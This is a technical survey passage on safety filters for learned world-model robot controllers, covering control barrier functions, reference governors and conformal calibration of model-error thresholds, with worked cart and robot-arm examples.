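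Kolathaya and Ames treat the disturbance as an error in the control input, which suits motors that don't execute commands exactly. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same enlarged set to account for such motor errors. A world model can also be wrong about parts of the dynamics that the input doesn't directly affect, so it needs the more general version, in which the disturbance is added directly to the change in state.

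A robust barrier function instead adds a margin for the model error to the filter's constraint. In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) require the predicted B to exceed the usual limit by a margin σ and show that σ = Lε is enough. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that reaches through a crowd of bottles and may push them, but must not tilt any by more than 15°. They trained the barrier on scenes with four bottles. With σ = 0.02, every run with 4 or 10 bottles was safe, but some runs with 20 or 40 were not. In those failures, the largest tilt averaged about 18° to 19°. Without the filter, the averages ranged from about 46° to 68°, depending on the number of bottles. A comparison with σ = 0.01 showed that too small a margin can lead to violations.

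These results don't test the theorem, because the two values of σ did not come from a measured ε and σ appears only in the training loss. At run time, the filter accepts any action whose predicted B is non-negative.

The designer can run an input-to-state safety filter without knowing the size of the disturbance. The theory relates whatever bound turns out to hold to the size of the possible violation, but the barrier condition must hold some distance outside the envelope. A robust barrier keeps the original envelope invariant, but the designer must know the bound in advance and the machine must be able to satisfy a tighter constraint. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, describe the robust approach as generally conservative, though less so with a better model.

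### From the latent state to the physical one

So far the guarantee concerns B on latent states, but the wall and the cart are physical. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove when a barrier on the latent state protects the physical system. Write s for the physical state, f(s) for the next one under the filtered controller, E for the encoder and f̂ for the latent model under the same controller. They define two kinds of model error:

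```
forward     ‖ E(f(s)) − f̂(E(s)) ‖ ≤ ε       compare latent states
backward    ‖ f(s) − E⁻¹(f̂(E(s))) ‖ ≤ ε     compare physical states
```

The forward error is the difference between the latent prediction and the encoding of the state the machine reaches. The backward error is the difference between that physical state and the prediction mapped back by E⁻¹, which picks one physical state for each latent state. Lutkus and colleagues call the bounds on these errors forward and backward conjugacy conditions, and each bound must hold for every state in a region. The continuous-time versions compare rates of change and use the derivative of the encoder to translate between the two spaces.

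The backward condition can be much harder to satisfy. Suppose the latent state contains only the gap between two cars on a road. If a model predicts the gap perfectly, the forward error is zero. But converting the gap back into two positions requires guessing where the cars are on the road, and the guess can be wrong by the length of the road. Either condition is sufficient for the theorem, where L is the Lipschitz constant of B if the forward error is used, and of B composed with the encoder if the backward error is used.

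The theorem also requires a latent safe set, which is the latent space minus the encodings of all failed physical states. A safe physical state is therefore excluded if it shares its encoding with a failed one, and the set is empty if every latent state encodes at least one failed state. The fiber defect measures how much safety varies among physical states with the same encoding, and it must be accounted for separately from ε.

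Suppose B satisfies its barrier condition on the latent model, and the whole set B ≥ −Lε/(1 − α) lies inside the latent safe set. Then, by the theorem, the physical states whose encodings satisfy this inequality form an invariant set that contains no failures. In continuous time the threshold is −Lε/λ, and the latent set it defines must also be closed and bounded. The designer therefore only has to check the barrier condition in the latent space, which may have far fewer dimensions than the physical state.

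Lutkus and colleagues tested the barrier theorem on two simulated vehicles. The physical state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each vehicle. The encoder keeps three, the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The other vehicle drives straight ahead at speed 1. A velocity disturbance of size 1 always pushes the controlled vehicle towards it. The latent model doesn't include this disturbance, so ε = 1.

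The vehicles have to stay at least 4.5 apart. The barrier is the distance between them minus a value larger than 4.5, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. With λ = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5. With λ = 1, it would have to enforce 5.5. The wheels can provably turn fast enough to satisfy the condition throughout the region, a check that the cart on the wet floor failed. Under the nominal controller alone, the vehicle would have come too close, but with the filter it reached its goal and kept the required distance.

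The experiment confirms the arithmetic in an easy case, where the researchers wrote the encoder and the latent model by hand and knew ε because they had chosen the disturbance. They leave control from images and probabilistic error bounds to future work.

### Counting only the errors that lower B

In the two-vehicle test, the disturbance always pointed in the direction that decreases B fastest, so the margin Lε/λ was exactly right. The margin is usually too large, because an error may be irrelevant to safety. If a world model misplaces a shadow on the floor, ε grows even though the risk of hitting the wall is the same.

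Lutkus and colleagues measured the difference on a learned two-dimensional encoding of a cartpole. Their experiment concerned stability rather than safety, but the bound has the same form. They estimated L at 25.60 and ε at 0.0183, which gave a bound of 3.13. Computing the effect of the errors on the certificate function directly gave 1.93.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) base a theory on this direct measurement in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*. Their theory, projection-to-state safety, requires a bound only on the error in dB/dt. In discrete time, the designer would bound the gap between B(z′) and B(ẑ′) and use that bound in place of Lε.

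For the cart on the wet floor, relying on the bound Lε can lead a designer to reject a barrier that works. Suppose the designer allows for the weak brakes and uses B = 10 − p − v²/2. At 4 m/s, a step of full braking raises B by 0.39 in the model but leaves it unchanged in reality. The error in B is therefore 0.39, which the increase in the model exactly covers. The bound Lε is 0.41, so the barrier would fail a check that used it.

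### Errors in the present state

Prediction error concerns where the machine will be after the next step, but the controller can also be wrong about where the machine is now. Suppose a camera has slipped on its mount, so the encoder always places the cart 20 cm farther from the wall than it is. The estimated speed is still correct and the model's predictions match every later encoding, so the prediction error is zero. But B is too high by 0.2 at every step.

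Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give a condition for this case. The filter receives an estimate ŝ that lies within a distance η of the true state s. For a control-affine machine, with ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)a, the condition is

∇B·F + (∇B·G)a + λB ≥ η(L_F + L_B + L_G‖a‖).

The filter evaluates the left side at the estimate ŝ. L_F, L_G and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of ∇B·F, ∇B·G and λB. The right side is the most the left side can change between ŝ and the true state s, so if the inequality holds at ŝ, the ordinary barrier condition holds at s. The bound η may vary with the image and, for example, be larger in poor light.

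The right side grows with the size of the action because the strength of the action's effect on B is uncertain. Finding the smallest correction is now a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a quadratic program but still convex.

If the cart's estimated position is 5 m and its estimated speed is 4 m/s, with η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the ordinary condition requires braking at 1.5 m/s² and the measurement-robust one requires about 1.7 m/s². If the estimated speed is 0.1 m/s or less, braking might not raise B, because the cart might already be rolling backwards. The system's drift then has to satisfy the robust condition without help from the action.

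Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, but a single image of the cart doesn't show its speed. Lindemann and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest using a sequence of images when the state includes velocity. They also require separate error bounds for the dynamics and for the state estimate. A controller that acts on a learned latent state needs both bounds if its barrier is defined in terms of physical quantities. The gap between DreamerV3's predicted and corrected latent states can reveal only errors in the dynamics, since the slipped camera leaves no gap.

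### How could anyone know ε?

The theorems define ε as the largest error over a whole region, but validation loss is an average over recorded data and can greatly understate it. For two sets of cartpole encoders from Mootz and colleagues, the mean squared error of the latent dynamics on held-out runs averaged 0.0035 and 0.0054, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.07. The largest measured errors averaged 0.96 and 1.29, so a margin based on the typical error would have been about 17 times too small to cover them.

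Among encoders that differed only in their random seed, the largest error per encoder ranged from about 0.2 to 2.3 in one set and from 0.4 to 3.5 in the other. A bound measured for one trained model therefore can't be reused for another, even if the architecture and data are the same.

The largest error in a sample is also only a lower limit on ε. To turn it into an upper limit, the designer must know how fast the error can change between neighbouring states. If it changes by at most K per unit of distance, and no state in the region is further than r from a sample, then ε is at most the largest sampled error plus Kr. Lindemann and colleagues use conditions of this kind, based on the density of the data and on Lipschitz constants, to verify a learned barrier. The number of samples needed grows rapidly with the dimension of the state. A grid with a hundred values per dimension has 10,000 points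 for the cart's position and speed, and 10¹² for the six-dimensional state of the two vehicles. A grid is impractical for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions. For a neural network, K is also usually either unknown or too large to be useful.

The theorem needs ε to bound the model error under the filtered controller. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) warns that a controller built from a learned model takes the system to states where that model may be inaccurate. The bound therefore depends on itself, because ε sets the margin, the margin changes the filter, the filter changes which states the machine visits, and those states determine ε. Bounding the error for every state in the region and every action the machine can take avoids this problem, but it gives a larger ε and may leave no usable envelope. Taylor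 and colleagues instead alternate between running the controller and retraining on the new data, gradually relying more on the learned correction. Their method, which they applied to a Segway, reduces the error but does not provide a bound on it.

A designer can also settle for a bound that holds with high probability. Suppose 99.9% of one-step errors in runs of the filtered controller stay below 0.02. A 1,000-step run would then contain about one larger error on average. With L = 1 and α = 0.9, a single error of 0.1 lowers B by at most 0.08 more than the margin allows for, and the effect fades over the following steps. But consecutive steps are similar, so a model that mispredicts a sliding bag at one step will probably mispredict it at the next. Ten such errors in a row would lower B by up to 0.52 beyond the margin. The useful statistic is therefore the weighted sum of recent errors, and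 calibrating it requires whole trajectories rather than individual steps.

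## Reference governors that rely on a learned model

A reference governor needs accurate predictions for as long as the command might stay constant, while a barrier filter only needs an accurate prediction of the next step. The cart takes 9.1 s just to reach the peak of its overshoot, and small errors in a learned model can build up over that time. The actor also has to issue commands that a governor can hold constant, which many world-model controllers don't do.

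### Commands that a governor can hold

When a DreamerV3 actor outputs motor torques, a governor has no reference to change and no inner loop to bring the machine to rest. If the actor instead sends waypoints or speeds to a conventional tracking controller, that controller is the inner loop and the waypoint or speed is the reference.

| Actor's output | What the cart does if it stays constant | Fallback |
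|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | keeps accelerating | none |
| Speed | settles at that speed and keeps moving | command zero speed |
| Waypoint | comes to rest at the waypoint | keep the previous waypoint |

Speed commands require a different test. Any constant forward speed eventually takes the cart into the wall, so a governor that checks constant references would allow only zero. It could instead predict the result of commanding a speed for one step and zero from then on, which leaves zero available as a fallback at the next step. If the constraint is on the tilt of a carried load rather than the distance to the wall, a constant speed is harmless and the ordinary test works.

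No one appears to have published a reference governor around a Dreamer-type controller, so this arrangement combines parts that researchers have tested separately. The governor needs a model of the machine and its tracking controller together. A designer could obtain one by training the world model with the tracking controller running and recording the governed reference g as the action. However, DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined trajectories of 16 steps, or 1.6 s at 10 steps per second, and the governor would have to predict at least 91 steps at that rate to reach the cart's peak. With one-second steps, the peak is only nine steps away, but the governor then has to allow for what happens between its checks.

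The governor can use a conventional model of the tracking loop when ordinary sensors measure the constrained quantity, such as the cart's position. Errors in the world model then affect only which waypoints the actor chooses. When the governor has to check the constraint from images, as with the spilled sweets, the guarantee also depends on the learned model.

*World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Brito and McNamee, 2025) comes close to this arrangement. It starts from a trained TD-MPC2 controller, which, like Dreamer, learns a latent state and a model of how that state changes. At each step, the model predicts the latent state that the base policy's action should lead to, and this prediction is the reference. A second network adds a correction to the action. While the robot runs, the method adjusts this network to bring the latent state the robot reaches closer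 to the prediction. If a motor weakens, the correction grows until the robot moves as predicted. In simulation, a two-legged walker whose motor strengths drifted continuously earned a reward of about 361 with this method, 312 with TD-MPC2 and 233 with no adaptation.

The method has no safety constraints. A governor would also need a different kind of reference, because a walking robot can't hold a state predicted one step ahead when its leg is in mid-swing. The inner loop also lacks a proof of stability. Brito and McNamee state that the tracking error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηm² + ηM² at each step, where η is a positive step size and m and M are lower and upper limits on how strongly the action affects the prediction. Since m can't exceed M, this factor is never below 1, so the theorem as printed does not show that the error shrinks. In a simpler test with a point mass, the controller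 also overcorrected for a while after a disturbance ended, and a governor would have to predict such after-effects.

### From one-step error to a tighter limit

Suppose the governor holds g constant and predicts k steps ahead without new images. Let ε bound the one-step model error. Let ρ be the Lipschitz constant of the predicted loop, so that two latent states a distance d apart are at most ρd apart one step later. Each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error from earlier steps by at most ρ. Writing E_k for the resulting bound after k steps,

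```
E_0     = 0
E_{k+1} = ρ E_k + ε
E_k     = ε (1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1)) = ε (1 − ρ^k) / (1 − ρ)
```

For ρ = 1 the sum is simply kε. With ε = 0.02, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps ahead | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 23.3 |

With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.9, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ) = 0.2, however far ahead the governor predicts. This limit has the same form as the barrier filter's margin, Lε/(1 − α), but the designer chooses α, whereas ρ depends on the inner loop and the latent coordinates.

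The governor has to leave room for this error at each predicted step. If the margin function ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the constraint ℓ ≥ 0 becomes

ℓ(ẑ_k) ≥ L·E_k.

Control engineers call this constraint tightening. For the cart, if the error E_k is in metres, the predicted position after k steps must stay below 10 − E_k instead of 10.

With these tighter limits, the governor can still fall back on the old reference. After one step, the machine's latent state is at most ε from the predicted one, so the new prediction for a moment k steps ahead differs from the old one by at most ρ^k·ε. That moment was k + 1 steps ahead before, so its error bound has dropped from E_{k+1} to E_k, a reduction of exactly ρ^k·ε. The margin shrinks enough to cover any such change in the prediction, so the old reference still passes the test.

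This argument works for any ρ, but only for steps the governor had already checked. To keep the old reference available indefinitely, the check has to cover all future steps, so E_k must stay bounded. That requires ρ < 1, so the loop must contract. With ρ = 1.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound exceeds 1 after 19 steps. If the constraint margin is never that large, the governor has to reject every reference, including safe ones.

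A stable loop doesn't necessarily contract at every step. Suppose the model misjudges the acceleration of the cart's position loop by up to 0.07 m/s². With ordinary distance, taking position in metres and speed in metres per second, ρ is about 1.027 for steps of 0.1 s. The error bound is then about 2.6 m at the peak of the overshoot and about 50 m after 20 s. A better measure combines the position error x and the speed error u as

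√( x² + ((u + 0.2x)/0.346)² ).

In these coordinates, the difference between two trajectories under the same reference spirals inward, shrinking by 2% per step, so ρ = 0.98. The same acceleration error now gives ε = 0.02, and the bound levels off at about 1 m. For a cart at rest at 0, this lowers the first reference from 8.6 m to about 7.9 m. The cart can eventually settle at about 9 m, compared with 9.9 m with an exact model.

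Even this bound of 1 m is loose, since an acceleration error of up to 0.07 m/s² can displace the cart by at most about 0.6 m. The recursion gives a larger figure because it adds up the full size of every error, even though part of the error at any moment is in speed rather than position.

World-model training does not favour coordinates in which the loop contracts, so the designer would have to find a measure of distance under which it does, or train for one. It is unclear what ρ should mean for DreamerV3, because the model samples the next latent state and two runs from the same state can differ.

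### Keeping every model that fits the data

*Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen, 2026) proves safety for a governor that learns its model from recorded data. The method assumes that the machine and its controller together form a stable linear system with unknown but constant coefficients. It also assumes that the next output depends on a known number of past outputs and references, plus a bounded disturbance.

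Instead of choosing one best model, Nguyen keeps all coefficients that fit every recorded step to within the disturbance limit. The true system is one of them. One member of the set supplies the nominal prediction, and a radius around that prediction covers all the others. It grows according to

next radius = q · current radius + model disagreement + disturbance.

This is a more precise form of the recursion for E_k, because the governor computes the disagreement between models for each predicted situation instead of using one worst-case ε. The gain q takes the place of ρ and includes an allowance for how much the models differ.

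If q < 1 and the initial reference passes the test, the governor always has a safe reference, and the outputs satisfy the constraints at every sampling instant. Nguyen extends the proof to sensor noise with a known bound, but the designer then has to check separately that the machine is safe at the start. The proof does not cover the time between samples or show that the governed reference will reach the requested one. Some stable systems, such as the cart in ordinary coordinates, do not satisfy q < 1.

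The test used a simulated system with two outputs and one unknown parameter, whose true value was 1/3. Nguyen assumed only that the parameter lay between 1/8 and 3/4, and data from 12 recorded steps narrowed the range to between 0.317 and 0.350. The system then stayed within its limits in two runs of 12 updates each, one with sensor noise and one without.

In the test, for one output with a limit of 1, four steps ahead, the remaining uncertainty about the model took up about 0.00015 of the available room, while the cautious propagation of errors took up about 0.040, roughly 260 times as much. A tighter calculation of error growth would therefore have freed more room than a better model. One way to tighten it was to leave the past references out of the error radius, since the governor knows them exactly. This lowered q from 0.75 to 0.62 and, in the best version of the governor, raised the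 first permitted change from about 83% to 84% of the requested one.

These results depend heavily on knowing the structure of the system. When only one number was unknown, 12 recorded steps were enough that the possible models' predictions of the next output differed by at most 0.0078 in one test situation. Without knowing that structure, the bound from the data was 1.45, which is larger than the output limit. After four steps, the data alone gave no bound, because the test situation was not a combination of the recorded ones. A neural world model has many unknown numbers and its transitions are not linear, so a designer could not use this proof without major changes.

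### Learning how far the output will swing

The governor in *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) learns a function D instead of predicting the output step by step. For a given change of reference and the machine's current distance from its resting state, D gives the largest distance the output will ever move from its present resting value. The governor allows the change if D is no larger than the distance from the present resting output to the nearest constraint violation.

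The governor starts with no data on D, only a limit on how fast D can vary. The values of D at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d^(1/β), where the designer supplies L > 0 and β ≥ 1. Since D is zero when nothing changes, this limits D for small changes even before any learning. Each observed response then limits D for similar changes.

Suppose each trial starts with the cart at rest at 0, and β = 1. The true D is 1.163 times the reference. With L = 2, the governor can allow a first reference of 5 m, because 2 × 5 = 10. The cart swings out to 5.8 m, which leaves 4.2 m of room, so the next reference can be 4.2/2 = 2.1 m larger. The references rise from 5 m to 7.1, 8.0 and 8.3 m and approach the exact limit of 8.6 m, and the cart never hits the wall. With the more conservative L = 4, the first four references are only 2.5, 4.3, 5.5 and 6.4 m.

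Liu and colleagues prove that the constraints hold during and after learning, and that the governed reference reaches a constant command in finite time. They assume that the loop is stable at every constant reference and that the governor can measure the state. The designer must also know the distance from each resting output to the constraint and how long a trial has to run to capture nearly the whole swing. The proof fails if L is too small. A designer who has a model of the loop can calculate L and β from formulas if the loop is linear and stable, or estimate them using logarithmic norms if it is nonlinear. Without a model, the designer has to estimate them from experience or data.

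Because D does not record direction, the governor can also be too cautious. A cart resting at 8 m has only 2 m of room, so its reference may change by at most 1.7 m in either direction. The governor would reject a direct command to return to 0, even though the cart would move away from the wall.

In simulations under a range of operating conditions, the method kept a fuel truck from rolling over as the liquid sloshed in its tank. Liu and colleagues note that if D is stored in a neural network, approximation error may void the strict guarantee. A governor that learned D as a function of an image-based latent state would have the same problem, and would also need a valid L for that space.

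### When the model changes during operation

Oveissi and Goel study a controller that updates a linear model from new measurements at every step. The governor uses the latest model and treats it as fixed over a 200-step prediction horizon.

Suppose the cart has just left 0 with a reference of 8.6 m, and the model's estimate of the damping ratio then drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The predicted overshoot rises from 16% to 25%, so the cart would hit the wall. The scalar governor can't correct this because it only chooses references between the old value of 8.6 m and the desired 10 m. The governor in this study searches the whole range of references, so it could lower the reference to about 8 m. If no reference meets all the predicted constraints, it chooses one that keeps the predicted violation small.

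The simulations cover a linear system, an oscillator and a fluid-like system with 100 states. In the fluid-like system, the controller measured only seven states and fitted a model to them, much as a world model works with a compressed description. The constrained output stayed within its limit in all three simulations. However, for part of the time in the oscillator and fluid examples, no reference met all the predicted constraints. A violation in the model therefore does not always lead to one in the system itself, but during those periods the governor was running without a prediction of safety. Oveissi and Goel do not guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability, and they leave conditions for guaranteed feasibility to future work.

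Other adaptive governors obtain guarantees by assuming more about the system, as Nguyen describes. Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan (2024) combine a governor with an adaptive inner controller. They assume the nominal dynamics are known and tighten the constraints by a bound on how far the machine can deviate from its nominal trajectory. The correction network of Brito and McNamee has no such bound. Chakrabarty, Berntorp and Di Cairano (2023) learn admissible sets from simulations and narrow down the system's parameters during operation. Their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how accurate the parameter estimates and the learned classifier are.

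The governor of Shi, Wang and Wu (2025) may be the closest in form to a latent world model. It uses Koopman lifting, which describes a nonlinear system using additional coordinates that make its motion approximately linear. The governor optimises the reference over a prescribed range of uncertainty in its prediction data, so the designer still has to choose the size of that range.

### Safety margins that withstand disturbances

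Freire and Nicotra showed that, for an exact model, a dynamic safety margin Δ is also a barrier function when the reference is treated as part of the state. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) extends this result to machines with an unknown but bounded disturbance. For the margin to be robust, Δ must not fall below zero under a constant reference for any disturbance within that bound.

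The filter works as it does for an exact model, except that it first lowers the predicted change in Δ by the largest drop that any allowed disturbance could cause. Holding the reference constant still meets the barrier condition, so the filter always has a solution.

The proof requires known equations of motion that are linear in both the action and the disturbance. The inner loop must also be input-to-state stable, so that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations from the resting state. Model error can count as a disturbance if the designer can bound it throughout the safe set, but this approach does not show how to find ε.

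One way to build a robust margin uses a Lyapunov function V that no allowed disturbance can increase once V is above some level. The cart's energy doesn't qualify. When the cart is moving slowly, damping removes almost no energy, so a small push can add energy even if the spring term is already large. The square of the spiral distance from the previous example does qualify. For an acceleration error of up to 0.07 m/s² and references up to 10 m, it gives two conditions:

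```
V ≤ (10 − g)²       the cart cannot reach the wall
10 − g ≥ 1.01       the reference stays about 1 m from the wall
```

The second condition is necessary because disturbances can push the cart away from g until the spiral distance reaches about 1.01 m. The final reference can therefore be at most about 9 m, as with constraint tightening. But the first reference from rest at 0 is only 4.6 m, compared with 7.9 m under constraint tightening, because the Lyapunov function does not account for the direction the cart will swing.

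Freire and colleagues also construct margins from predicted trajectories, using the contraction of the inner loop to bound the effect of disturbances. They report that the robust margins withstood disturbances better than the ordinary ones in simulation. To use either construction with a world model, the designer would have to prove that the latent loop is stable or contracting, which the usual world-model training does not guarantee.

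### Networks that replace the optimiser

Some "neural" governors use a network to approximate the governor instead of the plant. *A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2025) trains a network to imitate a command governor that plans a sequence of references. The known plant model then predicts the result of the proposed sequence, and a simpler optimisation corrects the sequence. On a simulated fuel cell, this method was 23 times faster in the worst case than the full optimisation and performed almost identically. The constraints are soft, and the designer tunes the allowance for approximation error until no violations occur in tests.

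*A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions at every step. A network imitates the planner, and a governor replaces the network's action with the nearest one that keeps a known linear system within its constraints. The paper's proof holds no matter how badly the network imitates the planner, as long as the system starts in the admissible set. In one example, 50 steps took 1.2 s with this method and 8.5 s with the full planner.

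Both designs use the plant model to catch the network's mistakes, but neither has a component that would catch mistakes in the plant model itself. They therefore do not solve the problem of incorrect predictions from a world model.

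## Estimating model error while the system runs

The margins described so far depend on an error bound that the designer fixes before the machine starts. The bound has to cover the wettest floor the cart might drive on, so the filter brakes too early on a dry floor. A filter that measured the error during the drive could use a small margin on dry floors and a larger one on wet floors. In DreamerV3, the gap between the predicted latent state ẑ and the corrected state z provides such a measurement at every step. A filter could also use disagreement among several predictors or drops in the learned safety value. The designer has to set a threshold for any of these signals, usually by conformal calibration.

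### A threshold from nine test drives

Suppose an engineer drives the cart nine times and records the largest error in predicted speed from each run: 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.018, 0.021, 0.024, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.070 m/s. She wants a threshold that the largest error in a tenth run will exceed with probability at most 10%. If the ten runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the tenth is no more likely than any other to contain the largest error. Its largest error therefore exceeds all nine recorded values with probability 10%, so the threshold is 0.070 m/s.

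In general, with N held-out scores and a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(1 − δ)(N + 1)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 19 runs and the same 10%, this is the 18th score, so one unusually bad run no longer sets the threshold. With eight runs the rank would be nine, and no finite threshold gives the guarantee.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for the engineer's own set may be higher. The chance that new runs will exceed her threshold more than 20% of the time is about 13% (0.8⁹).

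She scores whole runs because consecutive steps tend to have similar errors and are therefore not exchangeable.

### Adjusting the threshold after every step

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that arrive in sequence and may change character along the way. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a latent safety filter. The method replaces the fixed δ with a working value δ(t), which it updates after every step:

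δ(t+1) = δ(t) + η(δ − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold at step t and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The threshold is the conformal threshold for δ(t), computed from all errors so far. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers δ(t) by 0.045, which raises the threshold. A step without a miss raises δ(t) by 0.005, so nine such steps cancel one miss.

Suppose the cart has driven 100 steps on a dry floor with errors below 0.03 m/s, and δ(t) is 0.1. The cart then brakes fully on the wet floor from earlier, where the speed error is 0.1 m/s at every step.

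| Step on the wet floor | δ(t) | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 91st of 100 errors, below 0.03 m/s | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 97th of 101 errors, below 0.03 m/s | miss |
| 3 | 0.01 | largest of 102 errors, 0.1 m/s | covered |

The threshold catches up after two steps. At 4 m/s, the cart travels almost 0.8 m in that time.

While the threshold covers every error, the rule keeps raising δ(t), which lowers the threshold until misses return. The method steers the miss rate towards 10%, even when a slightly larger threshold would have avoided every miss.

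Its guarantee needs no assumption about the errors, because it follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

share of misses = δ + (δ(1) − δ(T+1)) / (ηT).

The working value stays between −η and 1 + η. Once it is negative, the threshold is infinite and another miss is impossible, and once it is above 1, every step counts as a miss. The share of misses therefore differs from δ by at most

(max{δ(1), 1 − δ(1)} + η) / (ηT).

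With δ = δ(1) = 0.1, η = 0.05 and T = 200, which is 20 seconds of driving, this finite-time term is 0.095. The bound therefore allows misses on up to 19.5% of steps (39 of 200), nearly double the nominal 10%. The published bound is looser than safety requires, because the large term covers the case of too few misses. The same sum limits the excess of misses to (δ(1) + η)/(ηT), which is only 0.015.

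### Treating disagreement as a failure

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose model was never trained on images of the car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicts a trajectory into that region, the car in the prediction jumps to a safe position elsewhere. Each predicted image resembles the training data, so a check on the predicted state alone would find nothing unusual.

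Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action. After training the world model, the researchers freeze it and train five or ten small networks to predict its next latent state. The networks start from different random weights. They learn to agree where there are plenty of data, and usually give different answers elsewhere. Each network outputs a mean and a spread, and the disagreement score is

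u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. If all the networks predict that a tomato may bounce anywhere within 10 cm, both terms are large and u is zero. If each predicts a precise landing point and the points differ, u is large. For two networks with equal spread σ whose means are 2σ apart, u is about 0.38, and however far apart they move, it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The score can therefore show that the networks disagree, but beyond a certain point it no longer shows how large the error might be.

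Conformal calibration sets the threshold before the robot starts work. In one simulated task, Seo and colleagues took 100 held-out trajectories and found, for each, the score that 5% of its transitions exceed. They chose the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. With a probability of at least 95%, a new trajectory from the same source has at least 95% of its transitions below this threshold. Requiring every transition to be below the threshold made it so high that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions.

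This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will catch unfamiliar transitions, because the calibration set contains only familiar ones. Networks that always agreed would pass the calibration without detecting any unfamiliar transitions.

UNISafe then makes unfamiliar transitions part of the failure set by changing the margin function to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(threshold − u) },

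with a positive constant κ. The critic and backup policy train on this new margin in imagination, so the backup policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. At run time, the filter replaces the nominal action if its disagreement score is above the threshold or if the predicted next state has a low safety value. An extension in the paper also checks the backup action, and halts the robot and asks for help if the networks disagree about that too. Halting suits a robot arm beside a tower of blocks. It would not help the cart at 4 m/s, which still needs room to stop.

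In a simulated car test with few examples of failure, UNISafe, which uses disagreement, classed 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for the ordinary latent filter. From 181 difficult but safe starting states, UNISafe's backup policy stayed safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary filter's. The advantage disappeared when the training set contained 500 random trajectories instead of 50, with both filters reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

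The next task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A DreamerV3 controller proposed the actions, and Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not completed | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
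| UNISafe, variance of the means instead of u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe failed less often than the ordinary filter but intervened about five times as much. The version that used the plain variance of the networks' predicted means had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues say this is because it reacted to ordinary randomness as well as missing knowledge.

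A real arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had collapsed a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter. Because a replay continues its recorded commands whatever the filter does, this tests whether the filter can prevent a known accident, but not whether a controller can still finish the task after the filter intervenes.

### A threshold that follows the critic's errors

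Huriot and colleagues' adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi) adapts only the point at which the filter takes over, without changing how the safety value is trained. Once the next image arrives, the filter can check the critic by computing its latent-reachability training target y from the new latent state z′. The score is max{Q(z, a) − y, 0}, the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeded the target, so it is zero if the outcome was better than predicted.

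Adaptive conformal inference turns these scores into an allowance q, which covers the next score on about a share 1 − δ of the steps. Whenever it does, y is at least Q(z, a) − q. By its definition, y is also at most (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γV(z′), so the next state's value must satisfy

V(z′) ≥ (Q(z, a) − q − (1 − γ)ℓ(z)) / γ.

To keep V(z′) above a chosen minimum v, the filter accepts the nominal action only if

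Q(z, a) ≥ q + γv + (1 − γ)ℓ(z),

and otherwise executes the backup action. With γ = 0.98, v = 0.1 and ℓ(z) = 2, the critic's rating has to be at least 0.138 when q = 0, and at least 0.638 after a series of errors has raised q to 0.5.

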